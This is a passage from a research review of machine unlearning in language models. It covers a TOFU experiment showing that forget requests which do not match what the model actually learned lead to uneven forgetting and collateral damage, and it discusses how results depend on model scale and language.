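TOFU's forget set contains exactly the facts that the experimenter taught the model, but a person who asks a company to remove their data can't know which facts the model has learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the request doesn't match what the model learned. For each of 20 TOFU authors, they divided 15 facts into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups and never saw the third. The request to forget always included one learned group and left out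 the other. In one version, it also included the unseen group.

The table gives the average probability of the true answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| | Learned and requested | Learned but not requested | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request with learned facts only | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Request that adds unlearned facts | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

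With the first request, the model forgot five facts about a person, but its memory of five omitted facts about the same person faded hardly more than its memory of facts about unrelated authors. Adding facts that the model had never learned barely improved the intended forgetting and did much more damage to its knowledge of other authors. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients from these facts overlapped far more with those from the retain set, presumably because the model had no specific memory of the facts for the gradients to change.

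These experiments used only GA. NPO may have a similar problem because it initially weights every example equally, while SimNPO and WGA should be less affected because they give improbable answers little weight. A ranking based on TOFU's perfectly matched forget set would not show this advantage.

Kim and colleagues address this by questioning the model repeatedly about the person and building the forget set from the answers that stay consistent. This identifies what the model will output, but a consistent answer can still be false.

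### The size of the models and use in practice

Most comparisons of several losses use models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Dorna and colleagues ran all their own experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, and Batorski and Swoboda used models of 1 to 8 billion. Only a few tests used much larger models, such as Qwen3-32B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. RMU performed differently on Qwen3-32B than on the smaller Llama models, so a ranking found at one size may not hold at another, and even the same settings may not work.

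*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a gap in scale between experiments and real conditions. It adds that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so a ranking based on English questions may not hold for a multilingual product.

The public releases described in these studies are for research. RMU's designers released an unlearned version of Zephyr-7B, and Dorna and colleagues published more than 450 models, which together had over 20,000 downloads. Other researchers can use these models to check the results, but the releases are not evidence that any developer uses one of these losses in a commercial model.
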